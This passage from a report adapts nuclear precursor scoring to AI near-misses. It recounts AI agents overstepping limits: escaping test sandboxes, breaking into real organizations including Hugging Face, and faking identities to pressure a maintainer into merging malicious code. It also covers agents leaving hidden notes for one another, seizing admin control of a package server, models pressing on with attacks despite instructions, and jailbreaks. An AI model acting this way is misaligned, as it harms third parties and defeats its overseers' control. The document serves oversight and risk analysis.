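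The list leaves out cases where an agent tries to open a forbidden file on its developer's own system and is blocked. These events are equivalent to routine reactor trips and could be extremely common. If a service ran ten million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 hit a block, it would produce 36,500 such events a year, about 220 times the number of reports all American reactors filed in 2024. Developers should report them as monthly totals, so that the regulator can see a sudden rise without reading each case.

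Developers will not notice every event that belongs on the list. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The hospital in the example might spot the attempted login long before the developer did. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and a scoring program should also accept outside reports of near-misses.

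### Jailbreaks found by paid testers

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Many developers pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and the EU code lists such rewards as one way to monitor a model after release. A tester's success is not itself an initiating event, because no attacker was involved.

A jailbreak found by a tester reveals a degraded condition if the public could use the same version of the model. The safeguard would have failed against anyone who used that technique, just as a diesel generator that fails a monthly test would have failed in an emergency. The exposure period runs from the release of the vulnerable version until the developer fixes it. If the tester found the jailbreak before release, public exposure is zero and the developer needs only to record the finding, unless its own staff were already using the model in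 a way that relied on the safeguard.

Unlike a broken generator, which fails whenever the plant needs it, a jailbreak works only for someone who has found it. The analyst must also estimate how likely an attacker was to find the technique during the exposure period. An obscure method that took an expert three months to discover should score far lower than one that users were already sharing on a public forum.

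### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Evaluators often study a model with its safeguards removed to learn what it can do. The EU code asks developers to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures. If that version attacks a simulated company in a sealed test, no real barrier failed and no real target was in danger. The analyst should not score the result as a near-miss but should include it when estimating how often a model would attempt such an attack.

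The answer changes when the test affects anything real. If the agent leaves the simulation and reaches an actual company's network, the analyst should score the event and count the missing safeguards as failed, because the network was exposed to the version under test. The developer may say that customers would never have used the model in that state, which is a good reason not to assume that the same event would happen in the public version.

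Calling something an evaluation should not be enough to exempt it. SB 53's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. If a model hides a forbidden action during an ordinary programming test, the exception does not apply, and the event should also satisfy the fourth statement on the screening list.

### Many small events with one cause

Suppose that in 400 customer sessions over ten days, a faulty permission setting lets agents read files they should not see. Whether such repetitions count as one incident or many can greatly change the score, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question as an open problem.

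Suppose each session had a 0.5-in-a-million chance of reaching an end state. Scored separately, all 400 would fall below the NRC's one-in-a-million threshold and be excluded. Together, their chances add up to 200 in a million, which the NRC would class as an important precursor. This sum is an upper limit. If the same barrier protected every session and would have either held in all of them or failed in all of them, the combined chance could be as low as 0.5 in a million, the same as for a single session.

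The regulator should therefore treat the faulty setting as one degraded condition with an exposure period of ten days, and estimate how much the sessions relied on the same barriers. If one session came much closer to an end state than the rest, the analyst should also score it separately as an initiating event and keep the higher of the two scores, as the NRC does when a reactor trips with degraded equipment.

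The EU code lets developers cover similar serious incidents in a single report if they occur within the reporting deadlines for the first one. A scoring program could adopt that rule for near-misses but should end the grouping when the developer says it has fixed the cause. If the agents read forbidden files again the following week, the developer should file a new report, because the fix did not work or the diagnosis was wrong.

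## Scoring an AI near-miss step by step

Once a report has passed the screening, an analyst can score it in six steps:

1. Establish what happened, and when.
2. Decide whether it was an initiating event, a degraded condition or both.
3. Name the end state that the event could credibly have reached.
4. List the barriers that failed and the barriers that remained.
5. Calculate the score.
6. Record the assumptions that could change it.

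Most of the facts are in records that only the developer holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators obtain logs of what the agent did, documents on how the developer built and instructed it, and details of the tools it could use. Public incident databases usually lack the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, because reporting to them is voluntary and the reasoning may be sensitive. The analyst should also record when someone first knew each fact, so that others can later tell whether a score could have come in time to help.

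Analysts will usually measure an agent's unsanctioned action against the cyberattack marker, which is unauthorized control of an important system. The loss-of-control marker will apply less often. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a definition under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, so an agent that attacks a company from a server its developer can switch off does not meet that definition.

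The analyst counts a safeguard that was off during a test as failed, but gives the barrier that stopped the event its ordinary chance of failing. The analyst could label each judgment in the record of assumptions "known" or "assumed", borrowing the labels from the European Commission's aviation rules, and then recalculate the score with each assumed judgment reversed.

### An unsanctioned action, with invented inputs

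Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment and tries to enter the control system of a city's water supply. The developer's staff notice and stop it. This is an initiating event, and the end state is control of the water system. To get there, the agent would have needed three barriers to fail:

| Remaining barrier | Invented chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff stop the agent in time | 0.2 |
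| The water company's login checks keep it out | 0.1 |
| The company's own staff remove it before it takes control | 0.3 |

If the barriers fail independently, the analyst multiplies the three figures:

P(end state | event) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006

The score is 6 in 1,000, even though the developer's staff stopped the agent. If nobody had been watching and the login checks had stopped it instead, the score would be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, five times higher.

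### A weakened safeguard, with invented inputs

Now suppose a faulty update weakens the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The developer discovers the fault after 90 days and finds no sign that anyone exploited it. The weakened filter is a degraded condition. The end state is the weapon marker, which means expert-level help was given to someone outside a test.

The analyst needs to know how often people make serious attempts to get such help, and how often those attempts succeed with and without the fault. Suppose people make 0.01 serious attempts a day, or one every 100 days. Suppose also that an attempt has a 0.002 probability of success when the filter works and 0.02 when it is weakened.

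Increase in probability ≈ attempts per day × days × (weakened success rate − normal success rate)

= 0.01 × 90 × (0.02 − 0.002) = 0.0162

The score is about 0.016. Calculating the probabilities exactly gives the same figure, so the shortcut is good enough here. If the developer had found the fault after nine days, the score would have been a tenth as high.

If the analyst later finds in the logs that someone made a serious attempt, the analyst should also score the attempt as an initiating event. That score is 0.02, only slightly higher. With the broken reactor pump, an actual initiating event raised the score more than a hundredfold. The increase is much smaller here because the developer should have expected 0.9 attempts in 90 days anyway, whereas reactor emergencies are rare.

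### The same two events by the aviation method

The list of AI barriers below uses the European scheme's arithmetic. Each weight is a placeholder taken from the aviation barrier with the most similar role.

| AI barrier | Similar aviation barrier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Containment: limits on what the model can reach | Design and maintenance | 5 |
| 2. The model's safety training and the filters around it | Regulations and procedures | 3 |
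| 3. The developer's or tester's staff | People noticing the danger | 2 |
| 4. The target's technical defenses | Warning systems | 3 |
| 5. People at the target | Late recovery | 1 |
| 6. Luck | Protections, including luck | 1 |

The developer's staff stopped the agent that attacked the water supply, and every later barrier remained. The weights add up to 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives a barrier score of 4. If losing control of the water supply could kill more than 100 people, the event scores X4, which is yellow and worth 100.

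Nobody is known to have tried to get past the weakened filter, so the analyst has to attribute the absence of an accident to luck. The sum is 1, the barrier score is 1, and the condition scores X1, which is red and worth 100,000.

The filter is the more serious of the two under both methods, but it is less than three times as serious by calculation and a thousand times as serious by the aviation values. If the fault had lasted 90 minutes, the calculated score would have fallen to about one in 90,000, while the aviation score would still have been X1. A regulator that used only the barrier method would therefore need a separate rule for duration.

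### The maintainer who rejected malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI ran the exercises 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

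In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no resulting harm. But one member of the public, who suspected the code was malicious, ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

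Three barriers were missing from the start. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

The proposed change was an initiating event. To reach the cyberattack marker, the agent needed the maintainer to approve the code, users to miss it, and an important system to install it. The failure probabilities here are again invented:

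| Remaining barrier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The maintainer rejects the code | 0.1 |
| Users or their security software catch it before it spreads | 0.3 |
| No important system installs it and gives the agent control | 0.01 |

The score is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. AISI is now introducing live monitoring, which would add another barrier. If monitoring failed one time in five, it would cut the score to a fifth.

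The last figure in the table matters most, because it depends on how widely people use the project. According to Willison's description of a diagram in the paper, the agent seems to have chosen the project after wrongly identifying it as connected to the exercise. In a message it left, the agent called the change number 3. GitHub, which hosted the project, numbers proposals in order, so the project was probably small or new, unless AISI altered the number. If the agent had picked a component that thousands of companies install, the last figure might be 0.5, and the score would be fifty times higher for the same behavior.

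An analyst could reasonably score the project that the agent chose, just as the NRC scores a plant in the condition it was in on the day of the event. A regulator more interested in the agent's behavior could use a typical project instead, much as EUROCONTROL's tool leaves out how busy the airspace was when a radar display failed. The analyst should record both scores, because the choice between them is a policy decision.

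A different problem with applying the barrier method to this case is that its list puts technical defenses before people, while here the users' security software would have acted after the maintainer. Without that software, the remaining barriers are the maintainer, who counts as a person at the target with a weight of 1, and luck, also with a weight of 1. The total weight of 2 gives a barrier score of 1. Counting the software adds 3, and the total of 5 gives a barrier score of 3. With the letter I, which in aviation covers one death or substantial damage, the event goes from I1 (yellow, worth 1,000) to I3 (green, worth 10). The barriers therefore need a different order for attacks that spread through other people's software.

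AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance". That description fits the lower barrier score better.

### Anthropic's open internet connection

After OpenAI disclosed a breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched its old records and found cases of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests knew.

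A later reassessment, Anthropic (2026), added a fourth incident. All four did actual harm:

| Model | Runs | What it did to real organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
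| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's systems and downloaded files |

An analyst can score a case even if it caused harm. None of the organizations is known to have lost control of an important system, so the analyst can still ask how close each case came to that.

The open connection was a degraded condition, and its estimated exposure period grew as Anthropic learned more. In July, Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April. It had stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, so the exposure period appeared to be between three and four months. In August, it discovered an incident from January. If the connection was open from then until 23 July, the exposure period and the score were both roughly double what the first account implied.

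Anthropic had missed the January case because its first search, which relied on an AI agent, left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation group. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

#### A barrier that worked once

The internal research model eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic compared this favorably with how its older models had behaved. When Anthropic later replayed the same moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

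The replays give a probability of 0.945 that the model would carry on. Suppose the probability that the company would fail to notice is 0.9. That figure is invented, but the first two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Suppose also that the probability that the agent could use its access to take control of an important system is 0.05.

0.945 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

An analyst who trusted the model's restraint and assumed that it failed one time in 20 would have calculated a score of about 0.002. The score based on the replays is 19 times as high.

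The 0.945 figure covers only the next ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

The barrier method's fixed weights do not reflect this weakness. The model's training stopped the event and has a weight of 3, and luck adds 1, so the score is I2, which is yellow.

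Anthropic's other replays give rough failure rates for instructions. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since. An analyst should therefore count an instruction at the start of a run of ten hours or more as a weak barrier.

#### What the models believed

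Anthropic's July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. The reassessment withdrew part of that explanation. When separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed the evidence piece by piece, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment only about 1 percent of the time.

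If a model attacks only because it has been misled, correcting the instructions should restore the barrier. But when Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from following its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An analyst should therefore base the score more on what a model does under different conditions than on its own explanation.

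These scores apply to models tested without their usual filters. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The same runs would therefore have scored much lower in the public version.

### A tampered software image that nothing is known to have run

In July 2026, OpenAI's research network included a package server, which supplied software to agents that were not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events describes how an agent in a hacking test got around the server's protections. From 9 July, the agent replaced a trusted software image, used to set up test machines, with its own version. Any test machine that requested the trusted image could have run the agent's code automatically, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

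The bypass succeeded but had no known consequences. An analyst would treat it as a degraded condition because, for a time, the server could not be trusted to supply the right software. The exposure period is at most 11 days, since OpenAI blocked the research network's access to the server on 20 July.

The agent was apparently trying only to take over the target in its own exercise, so more would have had to happen to reach any of the end states. For the theft of a model's weights, for example, suppose test machines request the image 0.1 times a day, and running the agent's version leads to the weights leaving OpenAI one time in 2,000. The score is then 0.1 × 11 × 0.0005, or about 6 in 10,000.

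The absence of misuse is an assumption. Other agents gained administrator control of the same server on 13 July, so before marking the barrier "remaining, known", an analyst should check for requests in records that those agents could not have changed.

### OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026

The tampered image was a side event in a much longer sequence, which ended with agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account makes it possible to separate what staff noticed at the time from what investigators reconstructed later:

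| Date | What happened | What staff are known to have noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed | Nothing |
| 12 and 13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on the server | Nothing until about 26 May |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server, and others used strangers' exposed access keys to create pages on Hugging Face | A team saw notes and forbidden internet access at about this time |
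| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the server | An alert the next day exposed the notes and the misuse of the server, but not the administrator control |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | Responders found the administrator control and shut the server down |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, about a day after tests resumed | Nothing |
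| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |

After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize how much the agents were communicating.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, after a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and realized that the agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

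The agents caused real harm. They ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application run by another company's customer and relayed their attack through it. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents appear to have been looking for answers to their exercises.

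Whether this was a near-miss or an accident depends on the regulator's list of important systems. The agents gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines and showed that they could change another. If Hugging Face was on the list, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the agents had reached the cyberattack marker, in which case there is no near-miss to score. The agents did not reach the loss-of-control marker, because the models kept running on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

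### Whether earlier scores could have given warning

The earlier events can be scored using only what staff had noticed by each date. For agents to take control of an outside company's systems, four things had to happen. The probabilities are invented and stay the same from row to row unless the facts change:

- The agents get past the controls on outgoing traffic: 0.05 if the controls are sound, 1 if they have already failed.
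- Once online, the agents attack someone: 0.1 in ordinary training, 0.5 in a hacking test without filters.
- OpenAI's staff fail to stop them in time: 0.5.
- The company's defenses fail: 0.2.

| What the analyst knows | Calculated score | Barrier score (9 is safest) |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents in training have reached the internet | 0.01 | 5 |
| 27 June, from the alert alone: agents in a hacking test are misusing the package server | 0.0025 | 6 |
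| 27 June, from the alert and the May observation together | 0.05 | 4 |
| 5 July: agents have had administrator control of the server | 0.05 | 4 |

The exact values mean little, but the jump on 27 June does not depend much on them. An analyst who saw only the alert would assume that the controls on outgoing traffic still worked, but if they also knew about May, they would count those controls as failed and the score would be twenty times higher. Someone at OpenAI already knew about May. A search of earlier reports, like the one the NRC does for windowed events, could have connected the two observations two weeks before the breach.

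The barrier method gives the same ranking, but its warning depends on the severity letter. If the worst likely accident could kill more than 100 people, adding the May observation moves the score from X6 (green) to X4 (yellow). If the accident would only do substantial damage, every row in the table is green, including the one for 5 July.

Reporting deadlines would also have mattered if California's or New York's law had clearly covered the June alert. California allows 15 days after discovery, so a report could have arrived as late as 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by 30 June, leaving 11 days to act.

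#### Why repairing the server was not enough

A high score on 5 July would have helped only if it had kept the tests from restarting. OpenAI responded that day by taking the server offline, rebuilding it, closing the weaknesses and telling the company that makes the server's software. The agents found another weakness within about a day of the restart.

Rating the rebuilt server as sound, with a failure probability of 0.05, would have been a mistake. Agents had already got through the same server by at least two routes, so its ordinary failure rate was plainly higher than that. An analyst who used 0.05 would have scored the new tests at 0.0025, which is too low.

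The model had also changed. According to OpenAI, the internal research model behind most of the breach had trained while the notes and the internet access were available. Its rate of forbidden probing rose during one of the training runs that produced it, partly because some of that probing was rewarded. Replacing the failed part in a broken generator ends the danger, but here the model kept what it had learned even after the repair ended the exposure on the server. The exposure period for an AI event may therefore have to run until the developer retrains or withdraws the model.

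One cause of the behavior was visible in the tests. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed in their notes. AISI and Anthropic also found agents going out of bounds after a faulty setup had blocked, or seemed to block, the intended solution. When Anthropic gave its internal research model a way to give up without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A regulator could therefore treat a large share of unsolvable tasks in a hacking test as a degraded condition, which a developer can find and correct before any agent misbehaves.

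#### The problem of hindsight

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. But in June, staff had to judge this alert among whatever others they were receiving, without knowing which would come before a breach. If fifty other alerts that spring would also have scored 0.05 and led to nothing, the score would have been a poor reason to stop work.

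The outside reviewers cannot settle this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. In a fair test, analysts would score every security and behavior alert from April to July without knowing which ones preceded the breach, then check whether the alerts from late May and June stood out.

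OpenAI is now developing rules for when staff must escalate a warning. The rules will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. OpenAI's agents had done both by 26 May.

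## Where the probabilities come from and how far to trust them

To score a real event, a regulator would need probabilities it could defend in place of invented ones, such as a one-in-ten chance that a water company's login checks fail. Capability evaluations, safeguard stress tests, incident counts and expert judgment can each supply part of a score. Researchers have roughly checked estimates of reactor risk against a record of accidents, but nobody has been able to do this for catastrophic AI risk.

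### What each kind of evidence can supply

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as exploit a software flaw. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat the result as an input to a risk calculation, not as a measure of risk. If a model breaks into 40 percent of simulated networks, an analyst has some idea how well a real company's login checks would hold, but does not know how often the model would try or how quickly the company's staff would react.

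Such tests can also mislead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants worried that developers might tune models to a test, that a model might recognize a test and behave differently, and that developers do not publish results in a standard form.

A safeguard stress test comes closer to what an analyst needs because it produces a failure rate. If testers attack a filter 1,000 times and get through 20 times, the measured failure rate is 2 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate against those attacks is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 percent. The greater uncertainty is whether real attackers would use the same attacks. Anthropic ran this kind of test when it replayed the moment its research model broke off an attack, and the results raised that event's score nineteenfold.

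To turn an incident count into a rate, someone must also count the occasions on which an incident could have happened. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 percent, and Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or 0.004 percent. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but AISI counted every unsanctioned action by agents it had connected to the internet, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organizations. Records of incidents outside such tests are less complete. Jackson and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

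Expert judgment can fill the gaps. In a *Delphi study*, experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing or discussing the group's answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study with 272 experts. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by 2030.

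These ratings are hard to combine into an overall figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, but it would be only 10 percent if the same circumstances would bring about all of them. Jackson and colleagues also warn that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or past incidents to reason from.

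### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

One of the most detailed attempts to calculate AI risk comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine types of attack, from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's espionage. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

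The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Murray and colleagues first estimated every quantity for attackers without useful AI, using sources such as police, government agencies and security companies. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

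Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached answered that question for a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert made 50 estimates, with a range and a confidence level for each, then discussed them with the others and answered again. Because this process takes weeks or months, a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the full set of nine attacks, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

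A computer then drew a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, gives a spread of possible results. Each set of values came from a single expert's ranges, which preserves the pattern that an expert who is pessimistic about one quantity tends to be pessimistic about the others.

With AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, the estimated damage was higher than without AI for seven of the nine attacks and lower for the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' assessment that current AI tools might hinder attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the average.

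For the ransomware attack, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Scores for initiating events should be more reliable than scores for degraded conditions. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. An analyst scoring an initiating event needs only probabilities, because the attempt has already happened. Scoring a degraded condition, such as a weakened filter, also requires the number of attempts per day, which is the kind of quantity the two groups disagreed on more.

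Agreement between a language model and nine people does not prove that either is right. The same caution applies to *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents*, which checked the language model's accident probabilities against estimates by two of its own authors. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate the risk of language models is circular, and that a more capable model might bias its answers strategically.

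### What reactor analysts have instead

Reactor analysts start from much better data. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the laboratory that screens plants' reports for precursors also uses them to support studies of safety systems and of how often initiating events occur, including one study covering 1987 to 1995. Plants have many similar machines and test them on a schedule. If 100 similar diesel generators are each started once a month for ten years, that gives analysts 12,000 attempts. If 60 of those fail, the observed failure rate is 0.5 percent, and the true rate probably lies between 0.4 and 0.6 percent.

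*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks," whereas industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their processes.

More data alone would not close the gap. Engineers design a pump part by part, so they can work out how each part might fail. Touzet and colleagues explain that training a frontier model adjusts billions or trillions of numbers at once, so developers have no blueprint from which to predict the model's behavior.

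Reactor scores also contain judgment. *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* describes precursor probabilities since 1975 as relying mainly on structured expert judgment. That seems too strong for equipment that plants test every month, but it fits some inputs, such as estimates of how well a crew would improvise in an emergency. An AI regulator would also put judgment into its scores, but it would have far fewer measurements to use alongside it.

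### Barriers that fail together

The score of 0.006 for the water supply attack came from multiplying 0.2 (the developer's staff), 0.1 (the login checks) and 0.3 (the water company's staff). That is correct only if the failure of one barrier makes the others no more likely to fail. The general rule is:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first failed) × P(third fails | first and second failed)

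An agent skilled enough to evade the developer's staff may also be skilled enough to get past the login checks. If the checks fail half the time once the staff have failed, instead of one time in ten, the score rises fivefold to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03.

An analyst can also add a specific *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several barriers. Suppose that one time in 50, the agent has stolen the credentials of a contractor whom both the developer and the water company trust. The first two barriers are then useless, and only the water company's staff can stop the agent. The other 49 times, the barriers work as before:

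1/50 × 0.3 + 49/50 × 0.006 ≈ 0.012

A cause that is present only 2 percent of the time therefore doubles the score.

| Assumption about the three barriers | Score |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.006 |
| One time in 50, stolen credentials defeat the first two | 0.012 |
| The login checks fail half the time once the developer's staff have failed | 0.03 |
| The login checks fail only when both other barriers fail | 0.1 |

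The last row is the highest score possible with the three original probabilities, because the barriers cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails.

Ignoring common causes of failure distorts low scores the most. Five independent barriers that each fail one time in ten give a score of 1 in 100,000. If a single cause also disables all five one time in 1,000, the score rises to about 1 in 1,000, and adding a sixth barrier that the same cause disables would barely lower it. A regulator should distrust any very low AI score that comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of many barriers.

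Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. But modeling the link between every pair of quantities is impractical, because each link needs its own estimate and the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten.

One workable solution, used by Murray and colleagues, is to ask experts for the chance that an attacker completes each step given success at the previous one. The three-barrier example would still need three estimates. This shortcut is exact only if each step requires completing all the earlier ones, as when an agent has to pass one barrier to reach the next. When nobody can estimate these conditional probabilities, the analyst can report both the score that assumes independence and the highest possible score, which are 0.006 and 0.1 in this example.

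### Attackers and models that adapt

An attacker, unlike a worn pump, looks for gaps in a safeguard and can try again. If a jailbreak works one time in 50, 50 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Agents can also adapt. After OpenAI repaired its package server, its agents found another way through within about a day of the restart.

Past failure rates can also mislead because training changes what tests detect. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, which they may discover only in an emergency, as with a flat spare tire. It warns that training a model to pass tests for deception also rewards it for deceiving well enough to pass, so the measured failure rate would fall while the danger remained.

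The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers no precedent for scoring deliberate attacks. According to a footnote in its description of the ASP Program, the program does not evaluate security-related event reports. The footnote gives no reason, but a likely one is that an intruder's success depends on choices that no one can predict from a record of equipment failures. Many of the events that an AI regulator would want to score, including jailbreaks and attempts to steal a model's weights, are closer to these security events than to the events the program scores.

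To score a near miss, the analyst asks whether that particular attacker or agent would have got past the remaining barriers, which doesn't require forecasting every future attack. Testers can investigate this by attacking the same barriers and changing tactics whenever they are blocked. If such testing is impossible, the analyst can still give an ordered rating, like the one used for security breaches in European aviation.

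This reply works less well for degraded conditions, because the analyst has to estimate how many attackers there would have been and how skilled they would have been. A cautious assumption can replace part of the forecast. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they are using a modified downloadable model. This avoids underestimating clever attackers but makes the scores too high for ordinary ones.

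### Estimates that expire

An accurate failure rate can go out of date within months. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the hacking tasks in a benchmark called Cybench. According to Murray and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them in 2025. Testing login checks against GPT-4o would be a poor way to predict how well they would withstand Claude Sonnet 4.5. Criminals also change their methods. One ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now it increasingly only steals them.

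*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the pace of change as one reason the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. If a regulator took a year to settle on a failure rate for a type of filter, every developer might have stopped using that filter by then.

An estimate that is too old to reuse can still be right about the event it was made for. Like an NRC score, an AI score would describe the system as it was on the day of the event, in this case one version of a model behind one set of safeguards. Unlike with reactors, the developer must preserve both, or nobody will be able to rerun the event.

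The regulator could record the model version, safeguards and date beside each probability it may reuse. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that estimates should be updated when significant new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Plausible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of an important assumption. The participants also worried that the people doing this work have too few resources to keep up. If the regulator lacks the resources to update its estimates, it should withdraw the old ones.

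### Routes that nobody has modeled

A calculation covers only the routes to an accident that someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may therefore give only a lower limit on AI risk. Cybersecurity analysts can build scenarios from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, but no equivalent exists for loss of control or for chemical and biological weapons.

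Scoring a single event makes the task smaller because the event has already followed part of one route, but an analyst can still miss a branch. The invented score for the malicious code in AISI's test was based on the assumption that the code could spread only if the project's maintainer approved it. It left out the possibility that someone would run the code without that approval and without isolating it first. One member of the public did run the code without approval, but isolated it.

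Most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plant models omit fires and floods. For known gaps like these, the analyst judges whether the missing hazard would probably have pushed the score over the threshold, and the Commission does not expect an exact figure. An analyst scoring an AI near-miss could make the same judgment for each route that the calculation omits and record it beside the score.

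Such a list cannot include a route that nobody has imagined. Adding a missing route can only raise a score, so a low score is weak evidence of safety, though a high one may still be good evidence of danger. A developer should not be able to use a low score alone to show that its safeguards are adequate.

### Ranges, rankings and counts

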